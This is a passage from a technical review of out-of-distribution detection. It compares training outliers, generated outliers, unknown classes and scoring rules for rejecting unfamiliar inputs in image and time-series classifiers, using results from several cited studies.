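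Uniform noise is a poor substitute for unfamiliar photographs in training. An image with random pixel values looks like television static, and a network can separate static from cats without learning anything about aeroplanes. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to separate CIFAR-10 from such noise. It detected the noise perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other kinds of unknown was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Two models that estimated the density directly reached 0.57 and 0.58.

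Density can even be higher for unknown inputs than for known ones. In the example, a new class packed tightly around 0 would have a higher density than nearly all the known inputs. Zhang and Wischik use a similar case to explain why models of CIFAR-10 assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values but vary less, so they lie inside the range of the known images.

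A better density model may also detect unknowns less well. Li and colleagues consider known inputs from N(0,1) and unknown ones from N(2,1). The correct density falls on both sides of zero and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the known inputs far to the left assigns lower density to inputs further to the right. This is the ideal ranking for these unknowns and gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

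Density also depends on how the designer measures the inputs. If each x in the example is replaced by its percentile among the known inputs, the known inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they all have the same density. The ratio of two densities at a given input does not change, because the new scale multiplies both by the same factor.

This may help explain why density works better on a network's features than on pixels. Järve and colleagues estimated density from the features of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and got an AUROC of 0.87 against CIFAR-100. One of the pixel models that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested got 0.53 on the same pair. Järve and colleagues suggest that a transformation that makes the unknown inputs uniform may always exist, but they don't prove this.

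Other scores also imply a particular distribution of outliers. Zhang and Wischik discuss one that adds an image's compressed file size to the logarithm of its density. This is equivalent to dividing the image's density by its density under an outlier distribution in which simple, easily compressed images are common. They also show that rejecting inputs with uncertain class predictions is equivalent to assuming that outliers follow a version of the known distribution in which ambiguous inputs are more common. This fits the finding that confidence mainly measures ambiguity.

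### Where training has no examples

Evenly spread outliers can only cover a limited range. At x = 15, which is outside that range, the density of the outliers is zero, while that of the known inputs is tiny but positive, so the ideal network accepts the input with complete certainty. If the known inputs also had a limited range that excluded x = 15, both densities would be zero, and the ideal output would be undefined because it depends on their ratio, 0/0. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore advise choosing outliers whose distribution covers every possible input.

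Real training sets are finite, so an outlier distribution that covers every possible image is still not enough. Uniform noise could in principle produce any image, but nobody will ever sample a recognisable house number from it. The loss therefore has no terms for images like house numbers, and the network's output on them depends on its architecture and the details of its training. ReLU networks tend to be confident on inputs far from the training data.

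Bitterwolf and colleagues found that their two density models and the network trained on noise had very different AUROCs on two kinds of unknown, although in theory all three should have ranked inputs identically.

| Method, trained on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Classrooms |
|---|---|---|
| First density model (PixelCNN++) | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Second density model (VAE) | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Network trained against uniform noise | 0.71 | 0.35 |

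The theory also predicts no benefit from training the known-or-outlier output together with the classifier, but joint training helped in practice. With OpenImages as the outliers for CIFAR-10, it lowered the average FPR95 of that output from 23.5% to 19.6%, presumably because the features that separate the known classes also help to recognise unknown inputs.

Another of their experiments resembles the failure at x = −6. The known images were again from CIFAR-10, but the training outliers were all house numbers. Using $s_1$, the network with an unknown class rejected every house number in the test but accepted all the uniform noise. A classifier trained without outliers accepted 76% of the noise. When they trained a separate known-or-outlier output instead, it usually rated noise as more "known" than CIFAR-10 photographs (AUROC 0.39). Combining that output with the classifier's confidence,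 as in $s_2$, rejected all the noise, but the network with an unknown class still accepted 98.5% of it under $s_2$.

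## Collecting or generating the training outliers

Even an ideal network only learns how the known classes differ from the training outliers, so the choice of outliers largely determines which inputs it rejects. A designer can collect real outliers, such as photographs from the web, or generate artificial ones from the known classes.

### Letters and photographs

In 2018, Dhamija and colleagues noticed that training on one kind of outlier can protect a classifier against another kind without the reverse being true. Training their digit classifier with handwritten letters as outliers also made it better at rejecting CIFAR-10 photographs, as shown above, but training it with photographs did not make it robust to letters.

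They attribute this to how similar the outliers are to the digits. A network can separate digits from photographs with a crude cue, such as how much of the picture is black, and a letter passes that test as easily as a digit does. To separate digits from letters, the network has to learn which strokes make up a digit, and a photograph of a frog lacks those strokes too.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, made a similar case with two small clusters of known points in a square 100 units wide. They first scattered 100 outliers over the whole square, about one per 100 square units, and the network was still overconfident close to the clusters. They then put all 100 in the central area, 40 units wide, which raised the density to about one per 16 square units. Within the square, the network was now confident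 only on the clusters. More outliers would probably have made the first version work too, but the space of all possible images is too large to fill this way.

Nearness does not explain everything, however. Lee and colleagues also trained one network on house numbers with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, and another on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers. The table shows the share of unknown images each network rejected when trained without and with the outliers, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images.

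| Known data | Training outliers | Everyday objects (Tiny ImageNet) | Scenes (LSUN) | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 49.0% → 100% | 46.3% → 100% | 56.1% → 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 13.6% → 9.9% | 14.0% → 10.5% | 2.8% → 3.3% |

The variety of the training outliers probably explains the difference. The distance between CIFAR-10 and house numbers cannot explain it, because it is the same whichever dataset supplies the outliers. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles in many settings, and its pictures have much in common with the objects and scenes in the test, whereas house numbers mostly resemble one another. The network trained on house numbers as outliers learned to reject them almost perfectly (99.8%) but learned to reject nothing else.

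Outliers also need to lie on every side of the known classes, and even that may not be enough. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, again used two clusters in a square, but placed the outliers close around them. A network trained to give outliers equal probabilities was still highly confident about many points further out, while a network with an unknown class, trained on the same outliers, correctly labelled the distant points as unknown.

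This fits the theorem by Hein and colleagues, because a network without an unknown class has to assign points far from the data to a known class. Placing outliers on all sides of the data makes the network more likely to assign far points in every direction to the unknown class. Vernekar and colleagues could not prove that training always leads to this result. When they spread the outliers over the whole square, both designs worked.

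When the outliers come from a collection of real images, the designer also has to remove any images of the known classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that doing this by hand is laborious.

### How many outliers are enough

The earlier experiments with Tiny Images used very large outlier collections, but a few hundred images are sometimes enough. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) studied anomaly detection, where a single class, such as dragonflies, is known and everything else is unknown. They trained an ordinary two-class network to separate the known class from random photographs from the large ImageNet collection, excluding the usual thousand categories. The unknown test inputs came from 29 other ImageNet classes.

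With all the available outliers, the average AUROC was 0.977. About 256 random outliers were enough to beat 0.916, the best earlier result without outliers. Variety among the outliers helped, but less than one might expect. In a test on CIFAR-10, a network trained only to tell cars from beavers was already good at detecting things that were not cars.

These results depend on the known classes and on the choice of outliers. When all classes but one were known, the networks needed more outliers, presumably because a varied set of known images is harder to separate from everything else. The outliers also have to be informative about the unknowns. For factory products with small defects, such as damaged screws, random photographs were of little use in any number, since a network can tell screws from cats and lorries without examining the thread. The ordinary network had an AUROC of about 0.66,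 while a specialised method reached about 0.99.

Liznerski and colleagues use points on a plane to illustrate the usual worry about small outlier sets. If the outliers surround the known class, an ordinary classifier learns a closed boundary around it. If they are skewed, clustering in some places and leaving others empty, the boundary stays open on the empty sides and the classifier accepts everything there, which is the failure at x = −6 in the earlier example.

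A one-class method can reduce this risk by requiring known inputs to be close together. Liznerski and colleagues used one that computes the probability of "known" as

$$P(\text{known} \mid x) = e^{-\lVert h(x) \rVert^2},$$

where h(x) is the feature vector. A feature length of 0.1 gives 99%, and a length of 2 gives about 2%. Training therefore gathers the known inputs around zero and pushes the outliers away from it, in any direction.

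On photographs, this method did better than the ordinary classifier only when there were very few outliers (fewer than 8 for CIFAR-10 and about 32 for ImageNet). On small greyscale images of digits and clothes, it worked well with a single outlier, while the ordinary classifier needed many. The assumption that outliers are skewed therefore fits simple data fairly well but is too pessimistic for photographs.

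Liznerski and colleagues also searched for the most and least helpful single outlier for each of ten ImageNet classes. The one-class method reached an average AUROC of 0.79 with the best outliers and 0.39, which is below chance, with the worst. The search used the test results, so a designer could not have picked the best image in advance. The harmful images often had colours similar to the known class. Near outliers may therefore help only when there are enough of them to show what they have in common.

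A network pretrained on enough other data may need no training outliers. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions, can measure how well a picture matches a text. Liznerski and colleagues compared each picture with a text naming the known class, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and with the catch-all text "a photo of something". The AUROC was 0.985 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.99 on ImageNet, but only 0.59 on handwritten digits. Fine-tuning with outliers raised the AUROC on digits to 0.96. Liznerski and colleagues caution that the pretraining data may overlap with the test anomalies.

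### Generating images at the edge of the data

If useful outliers lie close to the known classes, a program might be able to produce them from the known images alone. Lee and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that an image x is real. In ordinary GAN training, the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator takes for real ones. Lee and colleagues added a second term, so that the generator minimises

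$$\text{average over generated images of } \Big[\log(1 - D(x)) + \beta\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x) - \log K\Big)\Big].$$

The first term keeps the images similar to the known ones. The second, weighted by β, is the penalty from outlier exposure, shifted so that it is zero when the classifier splits its probability evenly between the classes. It steers the GAN towards images the classifier is unsure about. Together, the two terms should produce images just outside the known classes. Training alternates between the GAN and the classifier, which learns to assign equal probability to each class for the generated images.

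In a demonstration with two clusters on a plane, the generated points surrounded the known data. However, Vernekar and colleagues pointed out that the classifier had already trained on outliers close to the clusters, so it could guide the generator to the edge. When they repeated the experiment without that training, the generated points covered only part of the edge and varied little, even after much tuning. This happened because the formula rewards each generated point for being at the edge but does not reward the set of points for covering all of it.

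The formula also steers the generator away from images that the classifier gets confidently wrong, although the classifier would learn more from these than from images it already scores evenly. An image of an aeroplane that the classifier scores as 97% dog and 3% cat would add 1.1β to the generator's loss, while an image with an even split would add nothing.

With CIFAR-10 as the known data, training with generated outliers raised the share of rejected scenes from 14.0% to 39.1%. Lee and colleagues emphasise that this was better than training with real outliers, but the real outliers were house numbers, a poor choice that had lowered the share to 10.5%. With house numbers as the known data, the share reached 98.9% with generated outliers and 100% with real photographs, which were a better choice of outlier.

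### Changing a known image until it is unknown

A method from 2018 starts from real photographs instead of random numbers. Neal, Olson and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, ask what a given image would look like if it belonged to no known class but otherwise changed as little as possible. They train an encoder E, which compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, and a generator G, which turns such a list back into an image. Starting from the list for a known image, they adjust it step by step to reduce

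$$\lVert z - E(x) \rVert^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{z_c(G(z))}\Big),$$

where z is the adjusted list and $z_c(G(z))$ is the classifier's logit for class c on the resulting image. The first term keeps the new image similar to the original. The second is the cross-entropy for "none of the above" when that answer has a fixed logit of 0, as in the 1990 version of the extra class with α = 0. It is 4.1 for logits of 4 and 1, and almost zero for −6 and −9.

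The output is an image that, for example, still resembles a cat but matches none of the known classes well. Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 such images and used them to train an unknown class. They then tested the network by treating six classes of a dataset as known and the other four as unknown. The AUROC rose from 0.978 to 0.988 for handwritten digits, from 0.886 to 0.910 for house numbers, and from 0.677 to 0.699 for CIFAR-10.

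The gain on CIFAR-10 is small. Neal and colleagues also tried averaging the encodings of two known images and decoding the result, but this simpler mixing gave no gain, with an AUROC of 0.675. They suggest that a mixture of two digits may well look like another digit, but a mixture of two animals is unlikely to look like a real animal.

### Generating features instead of images

An unknown input affects a classifier's last layer only through its features, so generating realistic images may be unnecessary. According to *Predictive Sample Assignment*, VOS estimates the distribution of each known class's features and samples outliers from regions where that class is unlikely. If a feature averages 10 for cats and nearly always lies between 8 and 12, an outlier might have a value of 6 or 14. The samples lie around the edge of each class. A later version makes no assumption about the shape of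 the distribution.

Other methods, including PROSER, mix the features of two known classes. A recent example is Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*. They pick two training images from different classes, with features $h_1$ and $h_2$, and compute

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \lambda h_1 + (1 - \lambda) h_2,$$

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. They measure the length of features from the average of all classes. After long training, the features of each class gather tightly around a centre, and these centres are about equally far from the overall average and from one another. If that distance from the average is m, the length of a mixture of two centres is

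$$m\sqrt{1 - 2\lambda(1 - \lambda)\Big(1 + \frac{1}{K - 1}\Big)}.$$

With ten classes, an equal mixture has a length of 0.67m, so it lies closer to the overall average than the known classes do. BootOOD increases this difference with an extra output, used only in training, that pushes the mixtures to be even shorter.

Mixtures can only lie between known classes. If a network had a single feature, with cats at −1 and dogs at 1, no mixture would reach −5 or 5. Wang and colleagues accept this limit because they want to detect near unknowns, which they expect to find between the known classes.

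With CIFAR-100 as the known data, BootOOD accepted 51% of near unknowns at the usual 95% threshold, compared with 55% for an ordinary network scored by its largest logit. It also did better than outlier exposure and VOS. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed only methods that don't use real outliers. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they call it competitive with methods that do.

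### What generated outliers inherit

All these methods use a model of the known classes to determine how an unknown input might differ from them. Neal and colleagues explicitly assume that known and unknown classes share the same space of encoded images. An encoder trained on cats and dogs may represent fur, ears and posture. Changing the encoding can produce a strange animal, but is unlikely to produce an aeroplane, because nothing in the training images required the encoder to represent wings.

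Feature-based methods have a similar limit. VOS samples outliers by varying the features the classifier has learned, in proportion to how much they vary within the known classes. If the classifier has no feature for wings, no sampled outlier can represent wings. This limit matters less when the unknowns combine familiar parts in new ways, as with characters that reuse the strokes of known digits.

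Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, combined generated outliers with real ones. OpenGAN trains a discriminator D to separate the features of known inputs from those of real outliers and of generated ones:

$$\underset{\text{known}}{\text{average}} \log D(h) + \lambda_o \underset{\text{real outliers}}{\text{average}} \log(1 - D(h)) + \lambda_G \underset{\text{generated}}{\text{average}} \log(1 - D(h)).$$

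Training adjusts the discriminator to increase this sum and the generator to reduce it. The generator therefore produces features that the discriminator currently misclassifies as known, and the region they cover shifts as the discriminator improves. After training, D serves as the score.

Kong and Ramanan tested this with Tiny ImageNet as the known data and four other collections: CIFAR-10, house numbers, handwritten digits and street scenes. The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 combinations in which the unknowns came from a different collection than the real outliers. For the middle row, they used real outliers only to choose among versions of the discriminator saved during training.

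| Training outliers | Discriminator sees pixels | Discriminator sees features |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Generated only | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Real and generated | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Training on real outliers from a single collection thus generalized poorly to the other three, especially for a discriminator working directly on pixels. Adding generated outliers helped a great deal. Using the classifier's features instead of pixels also helped, because the classifier had already learned to represent the content of photographs.

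The ranking was different for street scenes, where the known classes were 19 categories such as road and car, and the unknowns were image regions that the dataset labels "other", including pushchairs. With generated outliers alone, the AUROC was 0.71, below the 0.72 for the highest softmax probability. Real "other" regions from training images raised it to 0.86, and using both kinds of outlier raised it to 0.89. When only about 10 images supplied real outliers, generated outliers alone worked better, but by 50 images the real ones were ahead. The real outliers came from the same kind of street scene as the test, so the network trained on much of what it would later have to reject.

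### Outliers used for tuning

A method that generates its own training outliers may still need real ones. If OpenGAN's generator became perfect, its features would be indistinguishable from those of known classes, and the discriminator would be useless. Kong and Ramanan found that neither the last saved version of the discriminator nor the one with the lowest training error worked, so they had to select a version by testing it on real outliers.

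The choice of these validation outliers can greatly affect the results. Kong and Ramanan trained a discriminator on the pixels of Tiny ImageNet, using only generated outliers, and tested it on handwritten digits. The AUROC was 0.55, close to chance, when they selected the version that best rejected CIFAR-10 photographs, but 0.99 when they used house numbers for the selection. The discriminator that worked on features instead of pixels was much more stable, with no result below 0.93.

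Validation outliers also make methods harder to compare. With six classes of CIFAR-10 known and four unknown, Kong and Ramanan report an AUROC of 0.97 for OpenGAN's generated features, compared with 0.70 for the counterfactual images. However, their validation outliers appear to come from the same four classes as the test unknowns, which would give OpenGAN a large advantage. Lee and colleagues likewise used 1,000 images from each unknown dataset to tune their training settings.

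BootOOD has a related problem with its choice of score. Feature length gave an AUROC of 0.92 for CIFAR-10 but 0.43 for CIFAR-100, so Wang and colleagues used a different score for each dataset. They say they chose the scores using only known images, but it is unclear how they could tell from those images which score is best at rejecting unknown ones.

Dhamija and colleagues suggest training with half of the outlier classes and tuning the settings on the other half. This favors settings that also work on classes the network has not seen. But if all the outliers are photographs, a digit classifier tuned this way could still accept letters as digits.

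## Tests on kinds of input that training left out

Several experiments have tested whether training on outliers also helps with kinds of input that the outliers did not include. In most, it helped much less than with familiar kinds, and in some it did harm. However, one experiment from 2026 had nearly perfect results.

### A third dataset

In early experiments, researchers often trained a detector to separate known images from one collection of outliers, then tested it on new images from the same two collections. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tested detectors on outliers from a third collection. For example, a detector that had learned to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from handwritten digits might then have to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of clothes. Half of the test images were known and half were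 unknown, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The collections ranged from digits 28 pixels wide to photographs 96 pixels wide, and some tests used random noise. The most direct detector was an ordinary two-class network trained on known images and outliers. Its accuracy was almost perfect with two datasets but averaged 68% over all 308 combinations of three datasets. If it still accepted nearly all the known images, it must have rejected only about 36% of the unknown ones, because 68% is the average of 100% and 36%.

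Shafaei and colleagues found that two-dataset tests were most misleading for the detectors that could adapt most freely to the outliers. A threshold on the highest softmax probability has only one adjustable number, so it cannot be tuned much to digits specifically. A detector based on the pixel-by-pixel distance to the most similar training image was more accurate on average than the softmax threshold, but its accuracy fell towards chance on larger photographs. No method was reliable on those photographs, and even the best, a modified softmax score called ODIN, averaged below 80% accuracy.

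The 68% figure is limited evidence against unknown classes because each network trained on a single, often narrow collection of outliers. Few designers would use only digits as outliers for a photo classifier, and Lee and colleagues had already found that house numbers were poor outliers for CIFAR-10. The two-class network also did not learn to tell the known classes apart, and Bitterwolf and colleagues later found that learning to do so helps with detecting unknowns. The experiment shows that a detector can be nearly perfect on familiar outliers and poor on others, but it does not show how well training on a large, varied collection would work.

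Shafaei and colleagues advise using the most varied outliers available. They also believed that a reliable "none" class was not viable in practice, because nobody can define or adequately sample its contents, and because a network would have to be much more complex to represent them. But they assumed this and did not test it with varied outliers.

### Seen and unseen kinds on ImageNet

A more informative experiment tests the same network on both the kinds of unknown input it saw in training and kinds it did not. In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) divided classes from ImageNet into known classes, unknown classes used in training, and unknown classes held out until the test. They did this in three ways, using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, to control how similar the groups were.

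| Known classes | Training outliers | Held out until the test |
|---|---|---|
| All 116 dog breeds | 67 classes of other four-legged animals | 166 classes of things other than animals |
| 30 breeds of hunting dog | 31 other breeds of hunting dog | 55 classes of other four-legged animals |
| 151 classes of animals, plants and objects | 97 classes from similar groups | 164 classes from similar groups |

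All the photographs come from ImageNet, so a network cannot recognise the outliers merely by their source dataset. The test includes photographs of held-out classes and new photographs of the outlier classes used in training. The latter are the unknown inputs of a "seen" kind.

Bisgin and colleagues used these divisions in their large 2024 comparison. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in three ways: on known classes only, with an unknown class, and with the entropic open-set loss, which trains the network to give all known classes equal probability when the input is an outlier. The table gives the AUROC for two scores, the highest softmax probability and the highest logit among the known classes.

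| Known classes | Training | Softmax, seen kinds | Softmax, unseen kinds | Largest logit, seen kinds | Largest logit, unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs | No outliers | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| All dogs | Unknown class | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| All dogs | Entropic | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Hunting dogs | No outliers | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Hunting dogs | Unknown class | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
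| Hunting dogs | Entropic | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Mixed classes | No outliers | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Mixed classes | Unknown class | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Mixed classes | Entropic | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The network trained to classify 30 breeds of hunting dog shows the problem most clearly. With softmax scores, adding an unknown class raised its AUROC on the 31 outlier breeds used in training from 0.70 to 0.86. On other four-legged animals absent from training, such as cats and bears, the AUROC went from 0.77 to 0.76. The entropic loss did better, raising AUROC by 0.22 on seen kinds and about 0.05 on unseen ones, so roughly a fifth of the gain carried over.

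Comparing only the 0.86 with the 0.76 would be misleading, because the outlier breeds are more similar to the known dogs than the other animals are and so were harder to reject even without outlier training. In all three divisions, the network trained without outliers did better on the unseen kinds than on the seen ones. Each result should therefore be compared with the one for the same unknown inputs without outlier training.

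When the known classes were all dog breeds, the unknown class again helped almost only with kinds of input seen in training. The entropic loss raised the AUROC on unseen objects from 0.88 to 0.97, the best transfer to unseen kinds in the comparison with softmax scores. When the known classes were mixed, the AUROC on unseen kinds rose by 0.01 with the unknown class and by 0.03 with the entropic loss.

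The results are similar under strict thresholds. The next table shows the share of known photographs that each network accepted and labelled correctly when the threshold on its softmax scores was set to accept 1% of unknown photographs.

| Known classes | Training | 1% of seen kinds accepted | 1% of unseen kinds accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs | No outliers | 19% | 32% |
| All dogs | Unknown class | 37% | 37% |
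| All dogs | Entropic | 60% | 41% |
| Hunting dogs | No outliers | 11% | 19% |
| Hunting dogs | Unknown class | 24% | 15% |
| Hunting dogs | Entropic | 36% | 23% |
| Mixed classes | No outliers | no such threshold | no such threshold |
| Mixed classes | Unknown class | 30% | 24% |
| Mixed classes | Entropic | 38% | 29% |

In the cases marked "no such threshold" in the table, more than 1% of the unknown photographs had a softmax probability of 100%, to within the precision of the calculation, so even the strictest threshold would have accepted them. None of the three hunting-dog networks could meet a limit of one accepted unseen unknown in a thousand. With all dog breeds, the networks could meet this limit, but they classified only 8% of the dogs correctly without outliers, 15% with the unknown class and 17% with the entropic loss.

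The comparison between the two kinds of outlier training is not quite fair, because they weighted outliers differently. Bisgin and colleagues weighted the classes so that the unknown class counted as much as any single known class. With 116 dog breeds, all the outliers together had 1/117 of the total weight, less than 1%. For the entropic loss, each outlier counted as much as a known image, and outliers made up 37% of the training images. Palechor and colleagues had already suggested that such strong class balancing might worsen the unknown class's results. A different weight might improve them, but the low weight does not explain why the same network improved on kinds of outlier it saw in training but not on unseen kinds.

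### Changing the score instead of the training

The last two columns of the AUROC table suggest that some of the benefit on unseen kinds does not require outliers. The network trained on known classes alone, scored by its largest logit, had AUROCs of 0.97, 0.85 and 0.84 on unseen kinds. The networks trained with the entropic loss and scored by softmax had 0.97, 0.82 and 0.83. Changing the score of an ordinary network therefore worked about as well as training with tens of thousands of outliers, and it took far fewer resources.

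Combining outlier training with the largest-logit score brought little further gain, changing the AUROC on unseen kinds by between −0.03 and +0.01. On seen kinds, the entropic loss still helped, raising the AUROC for hunting dogs from 0.73 to 0.92. Much of its apparent benefit on unseen kinds may therefore have come from correcting for the way softmax discards the size of the logits. However, the largest-logit score is a poor test of the unknown class because it leaves out that class's own output.

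This does not hold at every threshold. When the threshold let the networks accept 1% of unseen unknowns, the ordinary network, scored by its largest logit, correctly classified 50% of all dogs and 28% of hunting dogs, more than the entropic networks with softmax. But with mixed classes it classified only 21% correctly, compared with 29% for the entropic network.

Stopping the training early had a similar effect in the 2022 experiments. Palechor and colleagues trained an ordinary network on all dog breeds for 120 passes through the data. With the rejection threshold set to accept 1% of the unseen objects, it classified 33% of the dogs correctly. A version saved after 20 passes reached 54%, about the same as the best version of the entropic network. Its accuracy without rejection was only one percentage point lower. The network did not train on outliers, but Palechor and colleagues chose this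 version by measuring its confidence on both outliers and known images.

Bisgin and colleagues also tried their own version of the PROSER method, which makes outliers by mixing the features of known classes. When they applied it to networks trained without real outliers, the AUROCs on unseen kinds of input were 0.88, 0.80 and 0.79, compared with 0.88, 0.77 and 0.80 for softmax alone. Generated outliers don't depend on a particular collection of real ones, but in this test they did not clearly prepare the network better for new kinds of input.

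Real outliers did help when combined with OpenMax, which lowers the scores of inputs whose features are unusually far from the average for a class. With all dog breeds as the known classes, and with the threshold set so that one unseen object in a thousand was accepted, OpenMax raised the share of correctly classified dogs from 8% to 28% for the ordinary network and from 17% to 36% for the entropic one. The gain is useful, but the unseen objects were very different from dogs. With mixed classes, Bisgin and colleagues found no method that improved much on a softmax threshold, and the results on unseen kinds were too close for them to identify a best method.

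### From CIFAR-10 to larger problems

These results seem hard to reconcile with the earlier successes of outlier exposure and the abstention class, which greatly reduced errors on CIFAR-10. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang and colleagues first reproduced such a success with outlier exposure, which raised the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 0.93 to 0.99 over six collections of unknown images. When six classes of CIFAR-10 were known and the other four unknown, it raised the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96.

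They then tested larger networks on photographs. The unknown images in these tests belonged to new classes of the same general sort as the known ones, such as other species of bird. The hard set of unknown classes resembled the known classes more closely than the easy set did. The outliers came either from Places, a collection of scenes, or from YFCC15M, which contains about 15 million web photographs. The table shows the AUROC for the easy set first, then the hard set, using the largest logit as the score.

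| Known classes | No outliers | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Birds | 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.70 |
| Cars | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.71 |
| Aircraft | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.67 |

Scenes slightly improved detection in the two ImageNet tests but made it worse in the other six. The web photographs made it worse in all eight, so a large and varied collection is not enough to improve detection.

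It is more surprising that photographs of streets and forests did harm than that they failed to help a network recognise an unfamiliar species of bird. One possible reason for the harm is that web photographs include many birds, cars and aircraft, some of them from the known classes. The same problem may also have limited outlier exposure on CIFAR-100.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the small and large tests to overlap between training outliers and test unknowns. They recorded the strongest response in the network's last block for each image and compared the distributions. For CIFAR-10, the 300,000 outliers had a distribution close to that of the unknown test images. In the large tests, the outliers and the unknown test images were less alike.

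This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The measure is crude, because two pictures with nothing else in common can produce equally strong responses. In one exception among the small tests, outlier exposure lowered the AUROC with softmax scores from 0.80 to 0.79 when some classes of Tiny ImageNet were known and others unknown. A collection of everyday pictures that generally resembles the unknown classes may not help if it resembles the known ones just as much.

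### Apple leaves and time series in 2026

An experiment on plant disease had a very different result. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained networks to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a set of images that fall outside ImageNet's standard thousand classes and that ordinary classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. The unknown test images came from separate collections of cars, textures and flowers. The table gives the AUROC.

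| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs, no outliers | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Separate outputs with an unknown class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The unknown class was almost perfect on collections that the network had not trained on, which is a success for the method. Shah treats this result as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison with the other methods because the unknown class needs labelled outliers from the start. But outlier exposure and energy-based fine-tuning also need labelled outliers, and they used the same 1,600 pictures.

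Part of its lead may come from other differences in training. The network with the unknown class started from weights learned on ImageNet and used a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so that its probabilities did not have to add up to 100%. Outlier exposure started from the finished softmax classifier and changed it at a low learning rate. The separate outputs already helped without any outliers, as the second row shows. Even from that better starting point, the unknown class raised the AUROC on flowers from 0.79 to nearly 1. (Shah's discussion gives 0.58 instead of 0.42 for softmax on flowers, but this does not affect the comparison with separate outputs.)

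The task was also unusually easy. All the known photographs show apple leaves, while the outliers show many kinds of object, so a network can succeed by learning what apple leaves have in common. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes cars and some flowers, so it probably already had features for many of the unknown images. A harder test would include leaves from other trees, or an apple disease outside the five classes. A leaf with an unfamiliar disease would be much closer to the known classes than the flowers, which Shah counts as near unknowns.

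*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) deliberately tests networks on a different kind of unknown from the outliers used in training. It uses 158 collections of time series, including heartbeats, sounds and movements, and treats each in turn as the known data. Near unknowns come from other collections of the same type of signal, and far unknowns from other types. The paper trains networks with far outliers before testing them on near unknowns, and with near outliers before testing them on far unknowns.

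The table gives FPR95, here the share of unknown signals accepted. Single-channel signals have one measurement at each moment, and multichannel signals have several.

| Training and score | Single-channel, near | Single-channel, far | Multichannel, near | Multichannel, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, softmax | 73% | 69% | 76% | 69% |
| Known-or-outlier classifier, distance | 13% | 3% | 13% | 7% |
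| New method without outliers, distance | 13% | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| New method with outliers, distance | 13% | 2% | 5% | 4% |

Outlier exposure did badly throughout. On near unknowns, an ordinary softmax classifier trained without outliers accepted 67% of the single-channel signals and 63% of the multichannel ones, and outlier exposure did worse. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on sounds or movements did not help it reject unfamiliar heartbeats.

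The other rows use a score based on the distance between a signal's features and those of the known training examples. The second row uses the same sort of two-class training that failed in the three-dataset test. In that test, the network's own output decided whether an input was known, but Lunardi and colleagues discarded that output and used the distance score instead.

The score seems to matter much more than the outliers. In one comparison on multichannel signals, the same trained network accepted 85% of near unknowns with softmax scores but only 5% with distances computed from the network. The new method worked almost as well without outliers, and adding them raised FPR95 on far multichannel unknowns from 3.3% to 4.2%. Mixing known signals with outliers to create more varied examples lowered it to 3.0%. Outliers of the wrong kind neither harmed nor helped this method much.

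### How far similarity explains the results

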